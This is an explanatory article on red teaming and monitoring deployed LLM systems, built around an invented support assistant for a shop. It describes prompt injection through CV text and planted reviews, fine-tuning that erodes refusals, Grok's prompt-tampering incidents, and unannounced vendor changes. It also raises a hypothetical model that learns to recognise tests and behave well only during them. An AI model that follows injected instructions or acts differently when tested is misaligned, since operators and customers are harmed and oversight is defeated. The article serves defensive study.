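# Continuous red teaming and attack detection for AI systems that keep changing

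## What changes in a deployed AI system, and what red and blue teams do

Continuous red teaming is the practice of repeatedly attacking an AI system while it is in service, with its owner's permission, to find out what a real attacker could achieve. Attack detection means noticing real attacks early enough to act on them. Both have to continue after launch because the system keeps changing. Staff reword its instructions and add documents, developers connect it to new tools, and the company that supplies the underlying model may replace it. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for such applications, observes that a model card, the developer's description of a model, covers a release and may no longer match the system in use.

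These systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also counts the prompts, document store, tools, monitoring and human operators as parts of the system, because the risk comes from how all the parts interact.

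### The parts, in the order a request meets them

The example used throughout is an invented online shop with a support assistant on its website. The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the system. A vendor owns the model, and the shop reaches it through an endpoint, the network address where the vendor serves it. The shop has added a system prompt, a collection of 20,000 documents, a tool that pays refunds up to a limit (say £100 per order), an input filter, and a log that its security staff monitor. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

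The message first goes through the input filter, a program that blocks or flags text that looks hostile. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites Llama Guard, a filter that is itself a language model, and NeMo Guardrails, which applies programmed rules. Both kinds can miss a request that is wrong only in context. In the paper's example, from computer infrastructure, a filter trained on harmful content may pass a well-formed change to access rights that breaks a company's separation of duties. In the shop, a polite request to refund somebody else's kettle would get through for the same reason.

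The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's text. The shop's prompt covers tone, the returns policy and what the assistant must not do. It is written in ordinary prose, and anyone with editing rights can change it in a minute. It is a poor place for secrets, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise designers to treat a prompt as configuration that an outsider may recover.

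The retrieval corpus is the collection of documents that the system searches for passages to add to a question. A search program compares the customer's message with the shop's 20,000 documents (manuals, the returns policy, delivery notices, customer reviews) and gives the model the few passages that match most closely. A new document has no effect until someone asks a question that retrieves it, so a bad one is hard to spot. Someone outside the shop's staff may also have written it.

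The model receives the standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the complaint about the kettle as a single sequence of text. The vendor can retrain the model or swap it for another behind the same endpoint. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe many leading models as closed, updated without notice and surrounded by safety layers that also change.

If the model's output contains a request for a refund, the refund tool runs. A tool is an ordinary program that the model calls by writing a structured request, which here contains an order number and an amount. This tool's permissions allow it only to look up orders and pay refunds up to the limit. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes its reply. Some systems have an output filter that checks the reply before the customer sees it. The shop has not installed one, though its vendor may run one behind the endpoint.

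Every step should leave a record in the logs. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a design for testing and monitoring such applications, records which documents the search returned and from which index, which model and provider produced the answer, and whether the answer passed the policy checks. The shop can record all of this, but not what happens on the vendor's side. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls rigorous audit logging infeasible for anyone who can only send text to a closed system and read what comes back. The shop can log more than that because most of the parts are its own, but it still can't fully track the model, which can change while its name in the log stays the same.

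Control over these parts is scattered, and so is the knowledge that one of them has changed.

| Part | Who can change it | Does the shop learn of the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The shop's engineers; the filter's supplier, if the shop rents it | Of its own edits, yes; of the supplier's, only from an announcement |
| System prompt | Any employee with editing rights | Yes, though the people who run security tests may not |
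| Retrieval corpus | Staff, suppliers who send manuals, customers who post reviews | Upload records exist, but few people read them |
| Model | The vendor; the shop, if it retrains a version of its own | Only from an announcement, or by testing |
| Tools and permissions | The shop's developers; the payment company behind the refund tool | Usually, through code review or a notice from the payment company |
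| Output filter | The shop, if it adds one; the vendor, behind the endpoint | Of the vendor's filter, perhaps never |
| Logs | The shop's engineers; the supplier of the logging service | Often only when somebody looks for an entry that is missing |

The shop should worry most about the corpus and the model, because outsiders can change both without going through the shop's release process.

### Controls that rest on behaviour and controls that rest on code

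A control is any measure meant to prevent, limit or reveal a harmful outcome, such as a refusal, a filter, a permission limit or an alert. Suppose the shop wants no refund above £100. It can write that rule into the system prompt and rely on the model to follow it, which is a behavioural control. Or it can use a code-enforced control by putting the check inside the refund tool, so that the program rejects any larger amount whatever the model has written. The two look the same in ordinary use, but if a customer persuades the model to approve a larger refund, only the check in the tool will stop it.

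Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer controls enforced by code, which they call "deterministic", wherever code outside the model can express the property that matters. An auditor can inspect such a control, and it does not depend on the model reasoning perfectly under attack. They argue that instructions and safety training improve behaviour, but only statistically.

Code also has limits. No program can tell from a chat whether the kettle was really broken. A cap of £100 per order doesn't prevent a hundred fraudulent refunds of £99 unless the daily total is also capped. Filters can be either code or behavioural. A rule that rejects messages above a certain length is code, but a filter that is itself a language model is behavioural, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it too.

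The two kinds of control are also vulnerable to different changes. The refund cap holds until someone changes the tool, its permissions or the software around it, and those changes tend to show up in the shop's code history. A refusal depends on the model, the prompt and the rest of the text the model receives. A change to any of these can weaken the refusal even if nobody edits the rule itself. The next section covers the evidence that this happens.

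### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, illustrates the indirect kind with a system that scores job applications. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. In the shop, an attacker could post a kettle review containing instructions for the assistant. The review would enter the corpus, and the assistant could retrieve it when a customer asks about kettles.

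The article's title compares the problem to an older flaw, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Engineers can fix that flaw thoroughly by sending the user's text separately from the command, so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model processes only a stream of tokens (words and word fragments) and nothing inherent in the stream separates instructions from data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. Marking untrusted passages can make an attack harder. Blocking known hostile phrases is less promising, because attackers can keep rewording them.

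He advises assuming that an attacker can confuse the model, and using code to limit what a confused model can do. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just fetched a customer's review could do only what the reviewer can do, so it could not issue refunds. A shop that wants its assistant to issue refunds automatically and draw on reviews will probably not accept this limit, and will have to measure the risk that remains.

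### Red, blue and purple teams

Two groups do the measuring. A red team is the people and programs that attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find out what an attacker could achieve. A blue team is the people and programs that record, detect and respond to attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the practice to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers against classified systems.

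In a purple-team exercise, the red and blue teams compare what the red team did with what the blue team noticed, attack by attack. Without that comparison, a red team can accurately report that its attack worked while the blue team accurately reports that it noticed no attacks. By 2016, the term was common enough in computer security that Miessler (2016) wrote *The Difference Between Red, Blue, and Purple Teams* to try to clear up confusion about it.

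In European finance, all three terms now have legal definitions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs attack tests on the live systems of banks and other important financial firms. It defines the blue team as defenders who do not know about the test, on the reasoning that forewarned staff would be more alert than usual and so alter the outcome. After the attack phase, the two sides replay the attack together. A shop's blue team may be two people and an alerting rule, and may often know that a test is coming. The Commission's reasoning still applies, so a detection rate measured with forewarned defenders is likely to overstate how well they detect attacks without warning.

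### How attacking an AI system differs

Red teams for conventional software and red teams for AI have so far worked largely apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers on conventional red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming. None of the 69 described an attack on an AI component. All of the 99 did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. Real attackers take whichever route is easiest, so Sinha and colleagues want a single discipline that tests the whole system. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different and that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. For the shop, the refund tool makes a strong case for testing the whole system, because a team that tests only the model would miss part of any attack that begins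 with a sentence sent to the model and ends with a payment made through ordinary software.

Attacks on AI systems, however, are written in ordinary language, so an attacker doesn't need to program and can try any language the model handles. Most testing is confined to English, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Outputs also vary between runs because operators commonly let the model choose each word partly at random. The same message may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Since a single failed attack proves very little, testers report the proportion of attempts that succeed.

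That proportion, the share of attack attempts that reach a stated harmful outcome, is the attack success rate. If the red team makes 200 attempts on the shop's assistant and 6 of them end in a refund that the returns policy forbids, the rate is 3%. An attacker who can try 100 times, with an independent 3% chance each time, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide to how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

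The success rate depends as much on the stated criterion of success as on the arithmetic. In the same 200 attempts, the assistant might have promised an improper refund in words 30 times, while the tool never paid more than £100. The same test could then give a rate of 15%, 3% or 0%, depending on the criterion. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against treating such outcomes as equivalent, since getting a model to produce unsafe text is less serious than getting it to send an unauthorised email. They ask evaluators to specify the asset being protected, the attacker's goal, the allowed actions and the criterion of success.

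Repairs also differ from those in conventional software, where a small code change often removes a flaw. Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Rewording the shop's prompt may lower the rate from 3% to 1%, but the weakness remains, and a later change can push the rate back up.

Suppose the red team makes 200 attempts in the first week of March and none succeeds. The following week, a manager trims the system prompt to make the replies shorter. A supplier sends 300 new manuals, and at some point in the month the vendor adjusts the model without telling anyone. The refund cap has not changed, but nobody can tell from the March figures alone whether the other changes are large enough to make the rest of the result out of date.

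## How retraining, prompt edits and new documents weaken controls

The manager who trimmed the shop's prompt and the supplier who sent 300 manuals both changed the assistant without meaning to affect its safeguards. An operator can also change it by retraining the model. After any of these changes, a careful shop will check the assistant's quality, perhaps by scoring its answers to 500 typical questions about deliveries and returns. Honest customers rarely ask for anything the assistant should refuse, so it can get a perfect score on their questions even if it has stopped refusing the requests it should.

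### Retraining on harmless examples

Operators usually fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples of the job they want done. The shop could download an open model (one whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are public) and fine-tune it on 5,000 good replies by its human agents. The training program takes each customer message, measures how unlikely the agent's reply is according to the model, and adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. The replies are harmless but include hardly any refusals, and nothing in the procedure penalises the model for refusing less often.

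*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) credits Qi and colleagues (2023) with showing that even harmless fine-tuning data can push a model towards harmful outputs. It treats this effect as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

Retraining can weaken controls quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Training made five passes through the examples in batches of 20, which adjusted the weights only 25 times. Before and after training, the team sent the model the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4o mini, another model, judged whether each answer was unsafe. The share of requests that drew an unsafe answer,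 called the attack success rate, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, averaged over two training runs.

The team also tracked general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and also with LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

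| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| Llama, all weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama, LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 7.3% | 74.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen, all weights, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% | 85.2% |

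Some teams would have noticed the headline result, because a fall of more than 13 points on MMLU is large. The fourth row is more worrying for the shop, because LoRA on 5,000 examples is close to what a small company would do. It raised attack success sevenfold, while MMLU fell by about three points and BoolQ improved.

Starting from a safer model did not help much. Guo and colleagues gave one copy of Llama extra safety training on 256 examples, which cut its attack success rate to 0%. After training on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7%, so the earlier score was not a reliable guide to the later one. Vetting the data helped only partly. Earlier researchers had blamed a minority of unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety training. When the team used one published method to pick the 100 examples with the least conflict, attack success still reached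 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

Guo and colleagues argue that a little fine-tuning can have a large effect because it disrupts the last layers of the network, which determine the output word. On their account, the model keeps its internal signal that a request is harmful, but fine-tuning disturbs the step that turns this signal into a refusal. At each layer, they compared the highest score for a word that would begin a refusal with the highest score for a word that would begin compliance. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose across the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and finished higher. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin between the two scores. Ten safety examples also brought attack success back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, which suggests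 that the model had not lost its knowledge of harm.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model became less safe during fine-tuning. They trained a model on harmful answers and noted the direction in which its weights moved. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured, at each step, how far its weights had moved in that direction. On their scale, the distance grew from 0 to 6 while a safety score fell from about 5 to 4. After that the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1. If separate rounds of fine-tuning add up in the same way, a team that retrains every month could see several small, tolerable drops in safety and then a collapse, with nothing unusual in that month's data.

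### Image models that improve and become less safe

The split between quality and safety is clearer in image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) started with versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, that had been trained or edited with eleven published methods to suppress nudity, violence and similar content. They fine-tuned each version on ordinary captioned photographs to simulate an "unintentional attacker", their term for someone who weakens a safeguard while adapting a model for an innocent purpose.

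After fine-tuning, all eleven methods produced images at least as good as before by the usual measures. The images matched their captions at least as closely, and their statistics moved nearer to those of real photographs. But some of the models became less safe. The paper's robustness score is R = 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in a harmfulness score after fine-tuning. As printed, the formula gives 0.5 when nothing has changed and less when the model has become more harmful. Four of the eleven methods scored below 0.5 after training on general photographs, and six did after training on captions in other languages. AdvUnlearn scored 0.159 in the general test even though its image quality had improved markedly.

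These scores are better for ranking methods than for estimating danger, since R is not the proportion of images that are harmful. The language result still matters to operators because adding a language is an ordinary business decision. ESD, another of the methods, scored 0.684 after the general photographs and 0.291 after the multilingual ones.

### How far the results carry over, and what prevention achieves

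A shop that fine-tunes a large commercial model can't assume the 75% figure applies. Guo and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion weights, mainly in English, and leave open whether the largest models are as fragile. A commercial vendor also runs the fine-tuning itself, so it decides which weights can change and can add safety examples. Even on one small model, the damage depends heavily on the task. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained LLaMA2-7B with LoRA, average attack success was 66.0% after training on maths problems, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Because results vary this much, the shop has to test its own fine-tuned model rather than rely on a published figure.

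Prevention works well in these experiments. The best all-round method that Alssum and colleagues tried keeps a small store of harmful requests, together with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. During fine-tuning the program minimises

L = L_task + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

where L_task is the error on the new job, f(x) the current model's scores for a stored request, z the stored scores and λ the weight given to safety. The second term grows whenever the model drifts from its old response to a harmful request. With a store of 250 requests, 5% of the size of the maths set, attack success after maths training fell from 66.0% to 0.5%. Accuracy on the maths itself dropped from 24.8% to 22.0%.

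A second drawback, which would matter more for a support assistant, is that the protected model can refuse more harmless requests. In a harsher trial, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, it refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that merely sounded alarming, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model. A support assistant with this protection might refuse to tell a customer how to kill the bacteria in a kettle. A gentler method, which stores no harmful requests and only keeps the model's internal states close to the old ones, cut those refusals to 3.0%, but it failed badly once the harmful share of the training data doubled.

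In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) tighten the limit on weight changes whenever a batch of training examples looks risky. Across five models of 3 to 8 billion weights, they report attack success of 1% to 9%, against about 97% without protection. The training examples were deliberately harmful, so the results are more relevant to sabotage than to the shop's harmless conversations. All these methods also require control of the training procedure, so a shop that uploads its data to a vendor's fine-tuning service has to ask whether the vendor uses one of them.

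### Prompt edits

A system prompt has no built-in rule about which line takes priority, and each line can change the effect of the others. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the assistant to match the customer's tone, forbids insults, and includes a sentence saying that the ban comes first. The manager who wants shorter replies deletes that sentence because it looks redundant. Polite customers get the same answers as before, but the assistant may now insult an abusive customer.

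Two similar incidents happened in public in May and July 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Both came from changes to Grok's instructions, and xAI published an explanation of each.

The first began on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to the xAI statement in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. It stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race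 relations freakout* criticized the explanation as far from precise about who was responsible or the technical details.

xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. Whoever made the edit got round it, as the company admitted in the statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI then promised safeguards to stop employees from updating Grok without a review. The shop, which lets any employee with editing rights change its prompt, has a weaker arrangement than the one that failed.

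On 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, an update to code that runs before the model brought discarded instructions back into use, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. With those instructions in place, Grok posted antisemitic and extremist replies, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. In its apology, reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company thanked the X users whose feedback had helped identify the abuse.

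None of the revived lines that Willison (2025) quotes called for extremism. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging, and another told it to follow the tone and context of the user's post. According to xAI's own analysis, the instruction about tone led Grok to prioritize consistency with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over its core values. Because the harm needed both the instruction and a hostile thread, a quality check that sent Grok single questions outside a thread would probably have found it livelier but otherwise normal.

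A shop that monitors only its prompt file for edits would also have missed the July failure, because the change was in the code that assembles the prompt. To catch it, the shop has to record and compare the complete text that reaches the model. It also cannot rely on users to report failures. Grok's July failure lasted 16 hours even though it happened on a public network, in front of users and journalists. The shop's assistant talks to each customer in a private chat, and a customer who has just persuaded it to give an improper refund will not report the error.

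### New documents

After the July episode, Grok had another problem, this time caused by text it looked up. In a second post that month, Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of the fault, which affected its new model, Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web, and the search could return a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it might search for what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with that. xAI adjusted the prompts in response. The web is a retrieval corpus that the operator doesn't control, and here it contained records of the system's own earlier failure.

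The shop's 20,000 documents are tamer, but outsiders write some of them. For a hostile review like the one described earlier to work, the search program has to fetch it, and then the model has to follow it. The chance of harm on any one question is the product of the two:

P(harm) = P(fetched) × P(followed, if fetched)

A large corpus offers little protection, because the system retrieves only the documents that most closely match a query. One review among 20,000 can appear in most answers about kettles if its author imitated how customers ask about them.

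The quality check misses the review because it rarely causes a bad conversation. As a hypothetical example, suppose the search fetches the review for 60% of kettle questions, and the model then follows the review's instructions 5% of the time. Then 3% of kettle questions go wrong. If kettles account for 1% of all questions, that is 3 bad conversations in every 10,000, and a check of 500 typical questions has about an 86% chance of containing none. Reading a random sample of 200 documents from a corpus of 20,000 has only a 1% chance of including the review.

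A poisoned document doesn't have to contain instructions. A review might falsely claim that the shop replaces any faulty kettle without asking for it back. A filter that looks for hostile commands won't catch this, and an assistant that repeats the claim is answering from the documents, as it was designed to. As with the refund cap, the firmer control is in code. The refund tool can take its rules from the shop's policy settings, regardless of what the assistant has read.

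Permission errors expose files that were never meant for customers. The program that builds a search index copies text from the shop's file store, usually through an account that can read everything. The original folders may allow only the purchasing team to see supplier prices, but the index keeps that restriction only if somebody has programmed it to. Otherwise, a customer who asks why a kettle costs £40 may receive an accurate answer that includes what the shop paid for it. The same can happen when a manager restricts a file after the program has copied it.

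Instructing the model in its prompt to keep internal documents confidential is a weak remedy, because the model already has the text by then. At the time of each query, the search program should check the user's permissions and withhold any passage the user could not open directly. Quality checks may score an answer higher when it contains a leaked passage, because the passage makes the answer more complete. The employees who run these checks may also not notice the leak, since they often have permission to see everything.

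A new document without malicious content can still weaken a control by displacing another document from the search results. Suppose the search program passes four passages to the model for each question, and each of the supplier's 300 new manuals has a page headed "Returns and warranty". If four of those pages match a customer's question more closely than the shop's own policy does, the model won't receive the policy or its rule that refunds above £50 need a photograph. The policy is still in the corpus, unaltered, so checking the document won't reveal the problem. The manuals also improve answers about things like descaling a kettle, as the shop intended.

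Changes to the search program can alter which passages it returns, even when no documents have been added. Most such programs turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the embeddings nearest to that of the question. Replacing the program that makes the embeddings, or cutting documents into shorter passages, changes which passages are nearest. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), an account of a panel discussion, lists embedding drift among the operational problems that can lead to significant errors.

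Fetched text is part of what the model reads, so it can change whether the model refuses a request unrelated to that text. A vendor's safety figures for the model alone therefore do not describe the shop's assistant. The shop can measure the difference by sending the same forbidden requests with retrieval off and then on, keeping the model and prompt fixed.

### Systems that learn from their users

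The changes described so far require someone to start a training run, save a prompt or upload a file. In continual learning, the model's weights change while it serves users, in response to what they accept, reject or correct. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns this way. When it refuses a request, some users push back and say they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the system learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate people. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it or released a new version that would prompt a new test.

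The essay offers an argument but no measurements, and its author thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for the most capable models. The fine-tuning results above make the argument more plausible because they show that ordinary, well-meant data is enough to weaken controls. The shop's version would be worse in one respect, because customers stand to gain money by teaching the assistant to be generous, and a group of them could deliberately reward every lenient reply.

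Memory differs from retraining because saving a note such as "this customer prefers email" for later use changes an assistant's stored text without changing its weights. The note carries the same risks as any document that a customer can write, and the shop can delete it if it is bad. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative knows of no reliable way to selectively remove a habit that has spread through the weights. An operator that has kept an earlier copy of the whole model can still restore it, but would lose everything useful the model has learned since.

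Frequent testing is the obvious remedy, but if the test conversations enter the model's training data, the model may learn to recognise tests and behave well in them. The shop would have to keep its red team's conversations out of that data without marking them in any way the model could detect.

| Change | Control affected | Why a normal quality check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless examples | The model's refusals | Accuracy on ordinary tasks holds or improves, and the check contains few requests that call for a refusal |
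| Fine-tuning in a new language or style | Suppression of harmful content | Testers score the new language for quality and run the safety test, if at all, in the old one |
| Deleting or adding a line in the prompt | Any rule that the line had kept in check | The conflict appears only with unusual input, such as an abusive customer or a hostile thread |
| A code change that alters how the prompt is assembled | All the instructions in the prompt | The prompt file looks unchanged, and single questions get normal answers |
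| A document with hostile instructions or false claims | Limits on what the assistant says and does | Only a few questions fetch the document, and the model does not always follow it |
| A restricted file copied into the search index | Access permissions | The answer is accurate, and the testers have permission to see the file |
| Many new documents, or a new search method | Rules that reach the model only as fetched passages | The missing rule is still in the corpus, and most answers get better |
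| Learning from users during deployment | Refusals, and the validity of every earlier test | No release takes place to trigger a check, and satisfaction scores rise as refusals fall |

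## Vendor updates, and how to detect one that was not announced

The shop makes most of the changes described so far itself, or at least has records of them. But it relies on the vendor to announce changes to the model, which the vendor may do months ahead or not at all.

### Four kinds of vendor change

An upgrade that the shop chooses is the easiest kind of update to manage. The vendor releases a new version under a new name and keeps the old one running, and the shop switches by editing a line in its settings. The shop can run its security tests on the new version first and wait to switch until the results are good enough.

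Vendors also retire old versions, which forces customers to move by a date they did not choose. After that date, requests for the old version may fail, or the vendor may send them to a replacement. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected a change at that endpoint and matched it to an entry in Together's public changelog. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and receiving answers from the new one.

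*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts a vendor's change as silent if it materially affects what users see and the vendor does not publicly link it to a named version and a date. An undisclosed edit to a safety filter qualifies even if the model's weights stay the same. Withdrawing an update also changes the system, so when a vendor does this, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, its customers have a second reason to test.

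A serving fault is an accident in the hardware or software that runs the model, and it changes the model's output. A vendor can't announce a fault it hasn't discovered, so the output will sometimes change without notice even if the vendor discloses every deliberate change.

### What a pinned version holds fixed

Pinning a version means requesting it by an identifier that should always refer to the same model, usually a name with a date in it. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the vendor points at whichever version it currently recommends. Anthropic warns in its documentation, quoted by Abraham and Bucknall, that aliases "update over time". Google documents an alias that always points to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive models since May 2024.

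Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using public documents and ordinary customer access. All nine offer versioned identifiers, but only five document one that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of which dated version each alias currently points to. Seven publish safety figures, but none of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. One author did the scoring and the other then checked the evidence, so individual scores are open to dispute, but they searched specifically for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero.

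A team that pins a version is therefore trusting the vendor to keep that version unchanged. Even if the vendor does, the pin covers only the model. The vendor's filters, the instructions it adds to the prompt and its rules for routing requests can all change under the same identifier. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness in the choice of each token, which makes a model's answers more repeatable, but it doesn't stop the vendor from changing the model.

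Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it on every turn. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

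Anthropic had explained the March change in reasoning to users inside the product, so it was not silent. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's plain model endpoint, which the shop would use. They did affect its Agent SDK, a software kit for building assistants, so if a shop had used the kit, its assistant could have got worse even though the model stayed the same.

Pinning still seems worthwhile. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for a combined 6.9 years and detected no changes. They did detect a change in the GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft's Azure, so stability may depend on who runs a model as well as on its name. The shop should pin a dated version and note its retirement date as soon as the vendor announces one. It should also test the replacement while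 the old version is still running, so that it can compare the two.

### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

The best public account of serving faults is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September of that year.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would allow much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had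 at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

On 25 August, a configuration mistake made some servers occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. At about the same time, Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens. Its engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

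Users were complaining by early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, which it says was because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The 16% figure overstates the problem, since it covers a single hour near the end, and the routing error began at a rate of 0.8%.

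The low early rate is the bigger problem for a red team. If the shop had made 200 attack attempts in mid-August, with 0.8% of requests misrouted independently, one or two would have reached a faulty server on average, and there was a 20% chance that none would. Sticky routing makes a small test even less reliable, because a team that runs all its attempts in one session may reach only healthy servers or only faulty ones. Spreading the attempts over many sessions and several days would help.

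Anthropic's post-mortem is about the quality of answers, and the company reports no increase or decrease in refusals. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where the routing error would have been visible.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

When the shop changes version, by choice or because the vendor retires the old one, it needs to know whether the new model resists attacks better or worse. Headline comparisons between versions can mislead, as a well-known early one did. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-4's answers in March and June and found that the share of its programs that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) still cites this as drift "without any version change".

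Critics objected that much of the drop came from formatting. The test counted only code that ran exactly as the model returned it, so correct code would fail if the model had wrapped it in formatting marks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues add that the two versions were explicitly different, so the study compares releases and is poor evidence of silent change. Formatting changes can still break software that reads the output automatically. If a new model wraps its refund requests in unexpected marks, the shop's refund tool may reject all of them.

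Chishti and colleagues tested 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models in a small trial. Login and database code stayed fairly consistent across versions, while structured output changed more. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could explain the result equally well. Other prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, even though the wording was identical. They did not attack the models, so the trial is useful for its method rather than as evidence about security.

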